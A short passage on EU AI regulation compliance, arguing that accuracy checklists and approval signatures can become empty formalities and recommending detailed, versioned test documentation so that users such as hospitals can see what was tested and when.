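Disclosure can also become a formality. *Article 15*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no checklist with an item on whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A system with very high error rates could pass that item. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, makes a similar point about oversight. A signature proves that somebody approved an output, but not what that person saw, which version of the model produced it or what confidence it displayed.

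EU AI Regulation Decoded recommends that every test document state the system and version, the date, who ran the test, the method and findings, which risks remain, who accepted them, and when the next review is due. A hospital could then see, for example, that a calibration test was run two versions ago.
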